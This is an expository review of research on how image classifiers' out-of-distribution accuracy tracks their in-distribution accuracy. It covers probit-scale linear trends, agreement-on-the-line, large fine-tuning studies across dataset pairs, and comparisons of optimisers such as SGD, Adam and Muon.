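*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) suggested that a test set mixes easy and hard images, and that the rebuilt set has a larger share of hard ones. Under this explanation, the trend would be a straight line in ordinary percentages, but the observed trends are straighter on the probit scale.

Recht and colleagues later replaced the two groups with a continuous range of difficulty. Each image has a difficulty t and each model a skill s, and the model labels the image correctly with probability Φ(s − t). Here Φ turns a probit back into an accuracy. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, then

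probit(accuracy) = (s − m) / √(v + 1).

A new test set has a different m and v, but each model's s stays the same. The probit of a model's accuracy on the new test set is therefore a linear function of the probit of its accuracy on the old one.

Describing each model by a single number s, its skill, assumes most of the conclusion. If models differ only in skill, a model's ID accuracy determines its skill and therefore its OOD accuracy, so nothing else about the model matters once its ID accuracy is known. Recht and colleagues offered this description as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

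### A theorem about random shifts

Miller and colleagues instead started from a simple description of the data and derived the line from it. Their setting has two classes and the following ingredients:

- The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability.
- The input x is a list of d numbers. In the ID data, x equals yμ plus noise, where μ is a fixed list of d numbers. The noise is normal and independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation σ.
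- In the OOD data, μ′ = αμ + βΔ replaces μ, and σ′ = γσ replaces σ. The positive number α scales the old signal and γ scales the noise. Δ is a random direction of length 1, with all directions equally likely, and β is the size of the shift in that direction.
- The classifier has a list of d weights, θ. It multiplies each input number by its weight, adds up the products to get θ·x, and predicts the sign of the sum.

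The theorem says that if θ is independent of Δ, then for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|probit(OOD) − (α/γ) × probit(ID)| ≤ (β / (γσ)) × √(2 ln(2/δ) / d).

The right-hand side shrinks as the number of input dimensions d grows, so when d is large, all such classifiers lie close to one line with slope α/γ.

1. The classifier is right when y(θ·x) is positive. In the ID data, this quantity is normal with mean θ·μ and standard deviation ‖θ‖σ, where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. It is positive with probability Φ(θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ)), so probit(ID) = θ·μ / (‖θ‖σ).
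2. For the OOD data, substitute αμ + βΔ for μ and γσ for σ. This gives probit(OOD) = (α/γ) × probit(ID) + (β / (γσ)) × c, where c is the cosine of the angle between θ and Δ.
3. Training used only ID data, so θ contains no information about Δ, and Δ points in a random direction relative to θ. In a space with many dimensions, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one, and c is typically about 1/√d. The last term nearly vanishes.

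Suppose the shift weakens the signal to 70% of its strength and leaves the noise unchanged, so that α/γ = 0.7. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.645. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 1.15, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 87.5%. For a classifier with 90% ID accuracy, the same calculation gives about 81.5%.

Miller and colleagues simulated this case with d = 100,000, β = 0.5 and σ of about 0.032. With these values, the leftover term is typically about 0.05 on the probit scale, or one percentage point for the classifier at 87.5%. Their logistic and ridge regressions fell on the predicted line, as did nearest neighbours and random forests, which the theorem doesn't cover.

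The result shows that a line can appear without any special similarity between training methods, as long as no method has information about the direction of the shift. But the setting is far simpler than photographs, and its line always passes through 50% on both axes, whereas the real fits are usually offset from that point.

### What breaks the line

Each assumption of the theorem suggests a way the linear relationship could fail. The first assumption is that θ and Δ are independent. An adversary who knows the classifier can aim the shift against it, and in the simulation a very small component in that direction is enough to move the classifier off the line. Changing c from roughly zero to −0.03 lowers the OOD accuracy of the classifier with 95% ID accuracy from 87.5% to about 75%. Extra training data that contain information about Δ may instead move a model above the line.

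The theorem also assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction. Without this assumption, two classifiers with the same ID accuracy can differ widely in accuracy under shift. Suppose one classifier uses only a feature with a noise variance of 0.01, the other uses only a feature with a noise variance of 1, and both have 95% ID accuracy. If a shift adds noise with a variance of 0.1 to both features, the first feature's noise variance rises elevenfold, and its classifier drops to about 69% accuracy. The second feature's noise variance rises by only a tenth, and its classifier keeps about 94%.

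In this setting, the training method affects OOD accuracy separately from its effect on ID accuracy. A stronger penalty on the size of the weights discourages a classifier from relying heavily on a few quiet features. In Miller and colleagues' simulation, the classifiers with the best OOD accuracy were trained with a strong penalty.

They tested the idea on real images. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so the variation in CIFAR-10 is much stronger in some directions than in others. When they added independent noise to every pixel, the linear relationship was weak, with an R² of 0.44. When they instead added noise of similar strength with the same covariance as the images, meaning the same pattern of variation and correlation across pixels, R² for the same models rose to 0.93.

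This is good evidence that covariance matters, because the experiment changed little else. But the theory can't be used to predict whether a new shift, such as a new camera or country, will act like a random direction. It also doesn't explain some of Miller and colleagues' own results, such as why many artificial corruptions give straighter trends on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

A line can also disappear because the ID test set is flawed. Camera traps take photographs in bursts, and an earlier version of iWildCam split the photographs at random, so nearly identical pictures of one animal could land in both the training set and the ID test set. Models could then score well on the ID test by memorising training pictures. With that version, fine-tuned models all had high ID scores but widely different OOD scores. The later version splits by date, and the correlation is much clearer. Some training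 settings also differed between the two experiments, but Miller and colleagues were confident that the split was the main cause.

### Models that get the same images right

Mania and Sra looked for the explanation in the models. They noticed that a stronger classifier is usually right on nearly every image that a weaker one gets right. For each pair of the 66 ImageNet models, they counted the images that the weaker model got right and the stronger one got wrong. These were less than 9% of the images for every pair, and less than 5% for about three-quarters of the pairs. If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made their errors independently, the figure would be 14%.

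To see how this leads to a line, take three models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and suppose each one classifies correctly every image that the weaker ones do. The second model then also gets right a block of images that makes up 10% of the data, and the third gets right another block of the same size. After a shift, the three models lie on a straight line exactly when the two blocks are still equally common. If the shift makes both blocks a little rarer or more common, by similar factors, the models stay near a line.

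The shift must therefore affect the blocks alike, even when the models are similar. If the first block grew to 40% of the new data and the second disappeared, the accuracies could become 50%, 90% and 90%. A mild shift does not guarantee a straight line either. Mania and Sra constructed three models with independent errors and a shift no larger than the one between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. The accuracies went from 60%, 70% and 80% to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model 16 points below the line through the other two.

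For the real models, they measured the shift on 274,560 events, such as "models A and B are right and model C is wrong". Between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the probability of each event changed by a factor of 0.69 to 1.38, to within one percentage point. This limit and the similarity of the models guarantee that three models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% lie within about 4.2 percentage points of a single line.

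The actual fit is several times tighter than that, so the argument explains a rough line better than a precise one. The argument is weaker for CIFAR-10.1, where the condition has to allow some rare events to become about 2.7 times as likely. This makes the formal guarantee poor, though the observed line is just as straight.

The argument still helps predict exceptions. A model is most likely to leave the line if it gets different images right than other models do, and Mania and Sra guessed that this was true of CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images. They did not test this guess, and they left open whether models resemble each other because of their shared training data, their architectures or something else. If the data are responsible, changing the architecture should move a model along the line, while changing the data could move it off the line, which would fit what Taori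 and colleagues found on ImageNet.

### Checking for the line without labels

Checking whether a line exists for a particular shift normally requires labelled OOD data, and with enough of it one could measure OOD accuracy directly. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way around this for neural networks in *Agreement-on-the-Line*. Two networks' agreement is the share of inputs to which they give the same label, right or wrong, so measuring it requires no correct labels. Baek and colleagues plotted OOD agreement against ID agreement for many pairs of networks and compared the result with the plot of accuracies. The table gives some of their fits on the probit scale.

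| OOD test | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10-C fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| iWildCam | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |

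The agreements formed a tight line on the shifts where the accuracies did, and were scattered on the rest. When both formed lines, the two lines had nearly the same slope and offset. Of the six shifts with a strong trend, only CIFAR-10.2 showed a statistically significant difference in slope. A practitioner with unlabelled data can therefore plot the agreements first, and trust ID accuracy as a guide to accuracy under shift only if the agreements form a line.

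The agreement line also gives an estimate of OOD accuracy. For ImageNet-V2, it has a slope of 0.972 and an offset of −0.274. A network with 80% ID accuracy has a probit of 0.842, which the line converts to 0.544, an OOD accuracy of about 70.7%. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 68.7%, so the estimate is two points too high. On the shifts with a clear agreement line, the method's average error was at most about two points.

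Nobody has fully explained why the slopes match. The match does not follow from accuracy on the line, and it does not hold for other kinds of model. Under artificial fog, random forests and nearest neighbours lie on the same accuracy line as neural networks, but the agreement between pairs of them falls on a different line.

Later tests covered many more shifts. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how well ten methods could rank models by OOD accuracy without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 OOD datasets. It scored each method by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right, around 0 if it is no better than chance and −1 if it is reversed. The agreement method scored above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, including ImageNet-V2 (0.996), OfficeHome (0.936), PACS (0.909) and FMoW (0.859). But it scored only 0.508 on iWildCam, 0.433 on DomainNet and 0.422 on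 TerraIncognita. On Camelyon17 it scored −0.637, so the models it ranked highest tended to be among the worst.

The method did poorly on all three datasets where Yu and colleagues tested models on a group for which a spurious feature is misleading. In CelebA, for instance, most of the blond people in the training photographs are women, and the test uses blond men. The rank correlation on CelebA was 0.162.

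A smaller test gave less encouraging results, even on PACS. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 models spanning four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularisation.

| Rank correlation with OOD accuracy | PACS | OfficeHome | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement method | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| ID accuracy alone | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
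| Circuit alignment | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The agreement method ranked the models no better than ID accuracy did. This is expected, because in its simplest form it passes every model's ID accuracy through the same rising curve, which cannot change their order. Unlike ID accuracy, the method also estimates the size of the drop, but here that estimate was off by about five points on average, compared with two or less on the shifts where Baek and colleagues saw a clear line.

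Banerjee and colleagues propose a measure called circuit alignment, which compares the parts of a network that produce each class's predictions in different training domains. It needs no data from the test domain. Its higher scores suggest that, on these three datasets, models differ in OOD accuracy for reasons that their ID accuracy does not capture.

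## The same test on 172 pairs of datasets

Most of Miller and colleagues' straightest lines come from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and their close relatives. In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) looked for the same pattern across a much wider range of shifts. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks on 36 datasets, starting from nine architectures with ImageNet weights. They fine-tuned each network on a single domain, such as the sketches in PACS, then tested it on held-out data from that domain and on every other domain with the same labels. This gave 172 pairs of ID and OOD test sets.

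Training on one domain is a harder test than the DomainBed procedure, which pools several. Wenzel and colleagues also varied the step size, the length of training, the augmentation and the number of training images, and they fine-tuned either the whole network or only the final classifier. They used only Adam, so the experiment doesn't test the choice of optimiser.

### Four patterns

For each pair, they plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy, and the plots fell into four rough types.

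Among networks trained on DomainNet's clip art, accuracy on its sketches rises linearly with accuracy on clip art, much like the trends Miller and colleagues found. Someone who improves in-distribution accuracy can therefore expect better accuracy on sketches too.

Networks trained on PACS sketches and tested on photographs form a vertical line when plotted. Nearly all have an ID accuracy close to 100%, but their OOD accuracies differ widely, so ID accuracy gives little help in choosing between them. Researchers call this underspecification: many solutions fit the training data equally well but behave differently on other data.

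When networks are trained on DomainNet's infographics and tested on its quick drawings, the line is horizontal and close to zero. Some networks are much more accurate than others on infographics, but all of them fail on the drawings. Improving ID accuracy further would not help with this shift, and a developer probably needs different training data.

For two of the camera locations in TerraIncognita, there is no clear trend between networks' accuracy at the first and their accuracy at the second, so comparing networks at the second requires labelled photographs from there.

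Wenzel and colleagues never saw OOD accuracy fall systematically as ID accuracy rose, though later work disputes how rare such cases are. They concluded that maximising ID accuracy is still a good strategy. Their results support the direction reading only weakly, because in three of the four patterns higher ID accuracy neither lowers OOD accuracy nor reliably raises it.

The pattern depends mostly on the dataset:

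| Dataset | Pairs | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| SVIRO | 90 | almost always vertical |
| DomainNet | 30 | almost always rising |
| OfficeHome | 12 | rising |
| PACS | 12 | rising or vertical |
| VLCS | 12 | rising or vertical |
| TerraIncognita | 12 | horizontal or no trend |
| FMoW, iWildCam, RxRx1 | 3 | rising |
| Camelyon17 | 1 | vertical |

More than half of the pairs come from SVIRO, a set of computer-generated pictures of the back seats of ten car models, where the task is to recognise what is on the seats. Wenzel and colleagues say the rising line is not typical, which is true if every pair counts equally. If each of the ten tasks counts equally instead, five show a rising line in almost all of their pairs and two more show it in some.

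Some of the vertical lines may also reflect a trend that is hard to see because the plots use ordinary percentages. On SVIRO, DenseNet169, the weakest architecture, averages 95.3% ID and 72.6% OOD, while DeiT, the strongest, averages 98.6% and 78.1%. The ID difference of about three points is barely visible on an axis from 0 to 100%. On the probit scale, however, the ID accuracies differ by 0.53 (1.67 and 2.20) and the OOD accuracies by only 0.18 (0.60 and 0.78). The nine architectures also rank in nearly the same order by ID and OOD accuracy, with a rank correlation of about 0.85.

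Wenzel and colleagues considered this explanation, that the ID test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. They rejected it because it implies that the same networks should do best on every new domain, but the order seemed largely random from pair to pair. The order is more consistent in their averages, where DeiT or Swin, another transformer, had the lowest OOD error on nine of the ten tasks. An easy ID test therefore probably accounts for part of the vertical pattern.

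ID error doesn't fully account for OOD error. On PACS, the ResNet-50 had a lower ID error (5.4%) than gMLP (7.0%), a network built from simple fully connected layers, but a higher OOD error (49.9% against 43.4%). Each OOD figure has a standard error of about three points, so this one comparison is only suggestive.

### A factor that appears only in OOD data

To get an overview of all the datasets, Wenzel and colleagues ran a factor analysis, a method that looks for a few hidden variables behind the correlations among many measurements. They recorded 16 measurements for each network trained on a full dataset. These included:

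- classification error;
- log-likelihood, which is higher when the network gives more probability to the correct label;
- calibration error, the mismatch between a network's confidence and its accuracy;
- error on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes chosen to fool the network;
- demographic disparity, which here compares predictions between two groups of images picked out by an algorithm.

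They took most of these measurements three times, on ID data, on artificially corrupted ID data and on OOD data. The analysis approximates each measurement c as

c ≈ λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + λ₃f₃ + λ₄f₄.

The factors f₁ to f₄ are uncorrelated with each other and have a different value for each network. Each loading λ shows how strongly a measurement depends on one factor.

Classification error and log-likelihood depend strongly on the first factor, on both ID and OOD data. This fits the direction reading, because networks with a low ID error tend to have a low OOD error as a result. The second factor is prominent in almost every OOD measurement and in no others. The other two factors correspond to calibration error and demographic disparity.

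The OOD factor is evidence against the view that ID accuracy determines OOD accuracy. If that view were right, the first factor would explain all the systematic variation in OOD error, and the analysis would not need a factor that affects only OOD data. Measurements on corrupted images hardly depend on the OOD factor, so artificial noise and blur seem to imitate a real change of domain poorly.

However, the analysis puts networks from all 36 datasets into one table. DeiT has an average ID error of 3.3% and an OOD error of 33.3% on PACS, compared with 27.5% and 28.9% on iWildCam. Even if the networks for every pair fell on a perfect line, the lines would differ, and that alone could produce an OOD factor. Wenzel and colleagues warn against this kind of pooling when they compute correlations. The OOD factor is good evidence against a single line for all shifts, which Miller and colleagues never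 proposed. The plots of individual pairs are better evidence than the OOD factor against a separate line for each shift.

### What predicts OOD accuracy besides ID accuracy

Wenzel and colleagues next asked which measurements best predict a network's OOD error. They computed a rank correlation for each pair and averaged the results, weighting each task equally so that SVIRO would not dominate. ID error had an average correlation of 0.49, the highest of any measurement on the training domain. That is modest for the best predictor, and far from the nearly perfect fits on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

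Error on corrupted images came close, at 0.44. But networks that do well on clean images also tend to do well on corrupted ones, so the second measurement may only repeat the first. To check, Wenzel and colleagues fitted a straight line to each pair,

predicted OOD error = a + b × ID error,

and subtracted the prediction from the actual OOD error. The remainder is the part that ID error leaves unexplained, much like effective robustness with its sign reversed. They then correlated each measurement with these remainders. For corrupted images, the score fell from 0.44 to 0.01, so testing on them added practically nothing. Error on adversarial images added little or nothing either.

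Calibration error is unreliable in another way, because its correlation with OOD accuracy is strong on both TerraIncognita and FMoW but has opposite signs.

Accuracy on a further domain predicted accuracy under domain shift better than any other measure, including ID accuracy. For a network trained on sketches and tested on photographs, for example, Wenzel and colleagues averaged its accuracy on paintings and cartoons. This measure still added substantial information after the adjustment. It requires labelled data from at least one extra domain, which a developer could instead use for training. The experiment does not show which use is better.

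Later attempts to find a better selection rule than ID accuracy using only the training domain have had mixed results. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) tests another rule for choosing among saved versions of a network. For ERM, the rule raised OOD accuracy by 0.35 points on OfficeHome but lowered it by 0.69 points on PACS.

Bae, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure*, tried to predict the drop from ID to OOD performance from the weights alone, using statistics of the weight matrices such as how evenly each matrix spreads its strength over different directions. Across 116 pre-trained models of many kinds, the best single statistic had a correlation of only 0.245 with the drop. When they divided the models into 15 groups by architecture and pre-training method and picked the best statistic for each group, the average correlation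 rose to 0.824, but the best statistic and even the direction of its effect changed from group to group. The 0.824 is probably too optimistic, because they chose the statistic separately for each group and the groups contain only 5 to 16 models. The number of parameters alone reached 0.686.

Accuracy on ImageNet, the pre-training dataset, was among the few measurements that still helped Wenzel and colleagues after the adjustment for ID error. They had only nine sets of pre-trained weights, so this result rests on few independent cases. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar result for agents that learn driving and table-top tasks by trial and error. The backbone's ImageNet accuracy had correlations of 0.92 and 0.86 with performance in changed surroundings. Performance in the training surroundings was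 a much worse guide, with correlations of −0.22 and −0.50.

Other results make ImageNet accuracy look less dependable. In ERM++, for example, ResNet-50 weights from a recipe tuned for ImageNet transferred badly. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) compared two public sets of weights for each of 20 architectures. The newer set always had higher ImageNet accuracy, but for some architectures the older set transferred better. The shape of the cloud of features that a network produces for each class predicted which set would transfer better more reliably than ImageNet accuracy did. But the transfer tests used new classes, so they did not measure OOD accuracy in the usual sense.

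### Augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues compared fine-tuning without extra augmentation to fine-tuning with one of two standard augmentation recipes, RandAugment and AugMix. RandAugment applies a few random distortions to each image, such as rotations and colour changes. AugMix blends several distorted copies of an image with the original. The table gives the average change in accuracy from using either recipe, in percentage points.

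| Training images | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.11 (not significant) | +1.99 |
| 100 per class | −0.22 (not significant) | +1.34 |
| 10 per class | +2.10 | +2.34 |

With only ten images per class, augmentation improved ID and OOD accuracy about equally. With more data, it raised OOD accuracy by one to two points but left ID accuracy practically unchanged, so a developer who measured only ID accuracy would have missed the benefit.

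This is evidence against the view that OOD accuracy can rise only if ID accuracy does. The previous year's PACS experiments had also shown OOD gains from augmentation, but without ID figures for comparison. Wenzel and colleagues' result is an average over many datasets, and they saw no large differences between tasks.

They also found that fine-tuning the whole network was better for most tasks when all the data were available. With ten images per class, training only the final classifier was better on 40% of the tasks.

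### Architecture

To compare architectures, Wenzel and colleagues chose the training settings with the highest accuracy on held-out ID data, as a developer would. The table gives error rates averaged over all the datasets, with standard errors of about 0.5 points for ID and 0.8 points for OOD.

| Architecture | ID error | OOD error | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 10.1% | 36.4% | 26.3 |
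| Swin | 11.1% | 37.1% | 26.0 |
| ViT-B | 12.4% | 38.4% | 25.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 12.4% | 40.6% | 28.3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 12.9% | 40.7% | 27.7 |
| ResMLP | 13.4% | 41.3% | 27.9 |
| gMLP | 14.0% | 41.3% | 27.3 |
| MLP-Mixer | 14.2% | 42.5% | 28.2 |
| DenseNet169 | 14.5% | 44.3% | 29.8 |

Apart from ties, the two tests rank the architectures in the same order. This strongly supports the direction reading when the factor is the backbone and the score is an average over many shifts. On a single pair of datasets, the same networks often form a vertical line or a shapeless cloud, so averaging can smooth out a lot of variation.

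Changing the architecture hardly narrows the gap between ID and OOD accuracy. Going from DenseNet169 to DeiT removes almost a third of the ID errors but less than a fifth of the OOD errors, and the best architecture is still 26 points less accurate on a new domain.

In this comparison, each point of ID accuracy came with about 1.8 points of OOD accuracy. At that rate, the 0.11 points of ID accuracy that augmentation added with full training data would have added 0.2 points of OOD accuracy, but Wenzel and colleagues observed two. Augmentation therefore seems to improve OOD accuracy partly independently of ID accuracy, while most of the difference between backbones appears in both ID and OOD accuracy.

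ViT-B and the ResNet-50 have the same ID error, but ViT-B's OOD error is 2.2 points lower. The architecture could explain this difference, but so could the pre-training, because the ViT-B weights were pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

The same problem affects the whole table, because each architecture came with its own pre-training recipe, including a different optimiser, augmentation and sometimes dataset. The DeiT weights, for example, came from distillation, in which a network also learns from another network's predictions. Wenzel and colleagues used one fine-tuning procedure, but that can't undo differences from pre-training. They encouraged more research on robust architectures while acknowledging that their results allow no firm conclusion about architecture itself. They measured the effect of choosing one public set of weights over another, which is the choice most developers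 face.

### Tests with newer backbones

Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with current backbones, but smaller studies since 2025 cover parts of it. On PACS, the OOD errors have become much smaller. The best ERM recipe of Sivaprasad and colleagues averaged 89.0% accuracy in 2021. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports average accuracies for simple classifiers trained with pooled ERM on the features of newer backbones. The best CLIP backbone with a reported average reached 96.7%, and the largest versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels, reached 96.1% and 95.4%.

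These backbones may have been pre-trained on similar pictures. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the standard benchmarks are no longer challenging enough for large models, possibly because of such pre-training. A smaller gap on PACS is therefore weak evidence that newer backbones generalize better to unfamiliar domains.

Medical images are less common in general pre-training data. The closest recent counterpart to the 172 pairs uses photographs of white blood cells. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) compared 15 backbones on four collections made with different equipment. They kept each backbone fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features to recognise five cell types.

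With one collection for training, every backbone scored a macro F1 between 0.980 and 0.997 on held-out images from that collection. On the most different collection, the scores ranged from 0.386 to 0.704. RedDino and Phikon had almost equal ID scores (0.994 and 0.995) but scored 0.704 and 0.410 there. The vertical pattern thus also appears with backbones that developers use today.

Over all 12 combinations of training and test collections, the median rank correlation between ID and OOD scores was 0.45, and in eight of them the backbone with the best ID score did not have the best OOD score. When Sharma and Tapadiva replaced the linear classifier with a nearest-neighbour rule, the median rose to 0.65, so the ranking depends partly on the classifier. The ID scores may be somewhat inflated, because cells from one patient could appear in both the training and the test images. The pre-training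 data for some of the backbones also included three of the four collections.

The results for chest X-rays were more reassuring. In *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025), the ranking of combinations of backbone, pre-training and image size stayed largely the same at other hospitals. With high-resolution images, DINOv3 was the best starting point on both external datasets, as it had been on the internal tests. The smallest drop was one point, from 79.3 to 78.3 on a scale where 50 is chance.

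*nnFoundation* (2026) reports results for a related task, outlining structures in three-dimensional medical scans, on seven pairs of ID and OOD datasets. The score measures overlap with the correct outline, from 0 to 1. Pre-training raised a convolutional network's ID score from 0.824 to 0.849 and its OOD score from 0.704 to 0.749. A pre-trained transformer scored slightly lower than the convolutional network without pre-training on ID data (0.822) but higher on OOD data (0.727). The uncertainty over seven pairs is large enough that this reversal could be chance, but every model scored lower OOD than ID, by roughly 0.1 or more.

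## Twenty thousand models trained with different optimisers

In a study released in 2022 and revised in 2023, Naganuma and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models with five optimisers to test the effect of optimiser choice, which Wenzel and colleagues had left out. Models trained with SGD or related optimisers usually did better under domain shift than models trained with Adam, even where ID accuracy was about the same.

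### What makes an optimiser adaptive

SGD with momentum updates a network's parameters θ in two steps. If g is the current gradient, then

v ← γv + ηg

θ ← θ − v

Here η is the step size, and γ is the share of the previous update v that carries over. Setting γ to 0 gives plain SGD. Nesterov momentum instead computes the gradient at the point where momentum alone would take the parameters.

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

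m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − ηm / (√s + ε)

These formulas leave out a correction that matters only early in training. RMSProp, the other adaptive optimiser in the study, also divides by the square root of the averaged squared gradient.

The constant ε prevents division by zero, but it also controls how adaptive Adam is. Suppose one parameter has a steady gradient of 0.1 and another has a steady gradient of 0.001. With ε at 0.00000001, a common default, the division cancels the size of the gradient, and both parameters move by η at each step. With ε at 1, the denominator is close to 1 for both, so the parameters move by about 0.091η and 0.001η, almost in proportion to their gradients, as they would under SGD.

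Adam with a large ε is therefore practically SGD with momentum, and it should do at least as well as SGD with momentum if the search covers all values of ε. Naganuma and colleagues wanted to compare adaptive with non-adaptive training, so they searched a wider range of ε than practitioners use but kept ε small enough for Adam to stay adaptive.

### Who won, and by how much

The researchers used ten datasets: the seven in DomainBed, Amazon and CivilComments from WILDS, and the Backgrounds Challenge, which tests whether a network trained on ImageNet can recognise objects whose background comes from a different photograph. They repeated two of the datasets with another network, making 12 tasks. For each optimiser, they used a search algorithm to look for the settings with the best ID validation accuracy, and recorded the OOD accuracy of every model trained during the search.

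Their first comparison holds ID accuracy roughly fixed. They sorted the models into bins by ID accuracy, averaged OOD accuracy within each bin, and compared momentum SGD with Adam where ID accuracy was high. Momentum SGD had higher OOD accuracy on 11 of the 12 tasks. This is the right kind of test for the nothing-else reading, which predicts no difference, but the matching is coarse because each bin is ten percentage points wide. On the example line in the first section, two models in the top bin with 90% and 95% ID accuracy would differ by seven points in OOD accuracy.

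The second comparison uses oracle selection, taking the best OOD accuracy each optimiser achieved. A non-adaptive optimiser did best on 10 of the 12 tasks.

| Task | Best non-adaptive | Best adaptive | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | 60.07% (Nesterov) | 46.82% (Adam) | +13.25 |
| DomainNet | 62.24% (Nesterov) | 58.48% (Adam) | +3.76 |
| Backgrounds Challenge | 80.09% (momentum) | 77.90% (Adam) | +2.19 |
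| Colored MNIST, ResNet-20 | 33.50% (momentum) | 31.47% (Adam) | +2.03 |
| Amazon | 54.66% (momentum, Nesterov) | 53.33% (RMSProp) | +1.33 |
| OfficeHome | 65.01% (momentum) | 63.82% (Adam) | +1.19 |
| TerraIncognita | 63.21% (SGD) | 62.31% (RMSProp) | +0.90 |
| PACS, vision transformer | 91.80% (momentum) | 91.26% (Adam) | +0.54 |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 89.55% (momentum) | 89.30% (Adam) | +0.25 |
| VLCS | 99.43% (SGD, momentum) | 99.29% (RMSProp, Adam) | +0.14 |
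| Rotated MNIST | 95.41% (momentum) | 96.40% (Adam) | −0.99 |
| Colored MNIST, four-layer network | 40.56% (Nesterov) | 89.30% (RMSProp) | −48.74 |

The non-adaptive group has three optimisers and the adaptive group usually has two, so the non-adaptive group has more chances at a high score. This doesn't explain the result, because momentum SGD alone also beats Adam alone on 10 of the 12 tasks.

The typical lead is about one point. On PACS it is a quarter of a point, whereas Sivaprasad and colleagues found gaps of four to nine points. Most of their gap probably came from poor settings for Adam. The scores seem to come from one left-out domain per dataset, since the 99.4% on VLCS is far above the 77.4% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported as the average over all four domains. Some of the smaller differences could easily change sign if a different domain were left out.

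The Backgrounds Challenge is better evidence. Momentum SGD and Adam reached the same best ID accuracy, but momentum SGD's best OOD accuracy was 2.2 points higher. The team tried only these two optimisers there because each model took 256 GPU-hours to train.

The non-adaptive optimisers had by far their largest lead on CivilComments. All five optimisers had similarly high ID accuracy there, while the adaptive ones did much worse OOD. However, Koh and colleagues had already reached 56.0% on this dataset with ERM, so 46.82% is low, and better settings might have closed part of the gap. On TerraIncognita, the non-adaptive optimisers also had clearly higher ID accuracy on average, which could explain their lead.

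### Colored MNIST and other shortcuts

Adaptive optimisers have a large advantage only on Colored MNIST. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, but 15% of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that relies on shape alone can reach at most 85% accuracy. A classifier that relies on colour can be right up to 90% of the time in training, but the same rule is right only 10% of the time in the test domain.

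Naganuma and colleagues attribute the adaptive optimisers' better results to overfitting. The non-adaptive optimisers learned the colour rule and did worse than guessing in the test domain. The adaptive ones reached 100% accuracy on the training data, including the wrong labels, which is possible only by memorising individual images. This memorising, though normally harmful, made the network less dependent on colour.

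This can't be the whole explanation, because RMSProp's 89.30% is above the 85% maximum for a model that uses only shape. The winning model must have relied on the relationship between colour and label that holds only in the test domain. Nothing in the training data favours that relationship, so oracle selection probably picked a model that had learned it by chance. RMSProp's advantage also disappeared with a ResNet-20, where both optimisers scored far below the 50% expected from guessing.

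Other experiments with spurious features have had mixed results. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam beat SGD on the worst-performing group in several datasets, including one where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious feature. It suggests this is because SGD tends to learn only the simplest useful feature, while Adam learns a richer set. Naganuma and colleagues found that SGD beat Adam on CivilComments, where models are also scored on the worst-performing group.

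*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) offers a way to reconcile such results. Muon is a newer optimiser that developers now use to train some large language models. The gradient of a weight matrix is also a matrix, which can be split into perpendicular directions of different strengths. Muon sets all the nonzero strengths to 1, so the update moves the weights equally far in each direction. In simple linear networks, SGD learns features one after another, strongest first, whereas a simplified Muon learns them all at the same rate.

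To see how this affects shortcuts, the researchers added one pixel to each handwritten digit, whose position gave away the label, and tested the networks on digits without the pixel. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with SGD did better, because the shape of the digit was the stronger feature and they learned it first. When the pixel was intense, the SGD networks learned the pixel first, and those trained with Muon did better. The better optimiser therefore depends on how prominent the shortcut is in the data. However, the scores are each network's peak during training, which a developer could find only with test data that lack the pixel.

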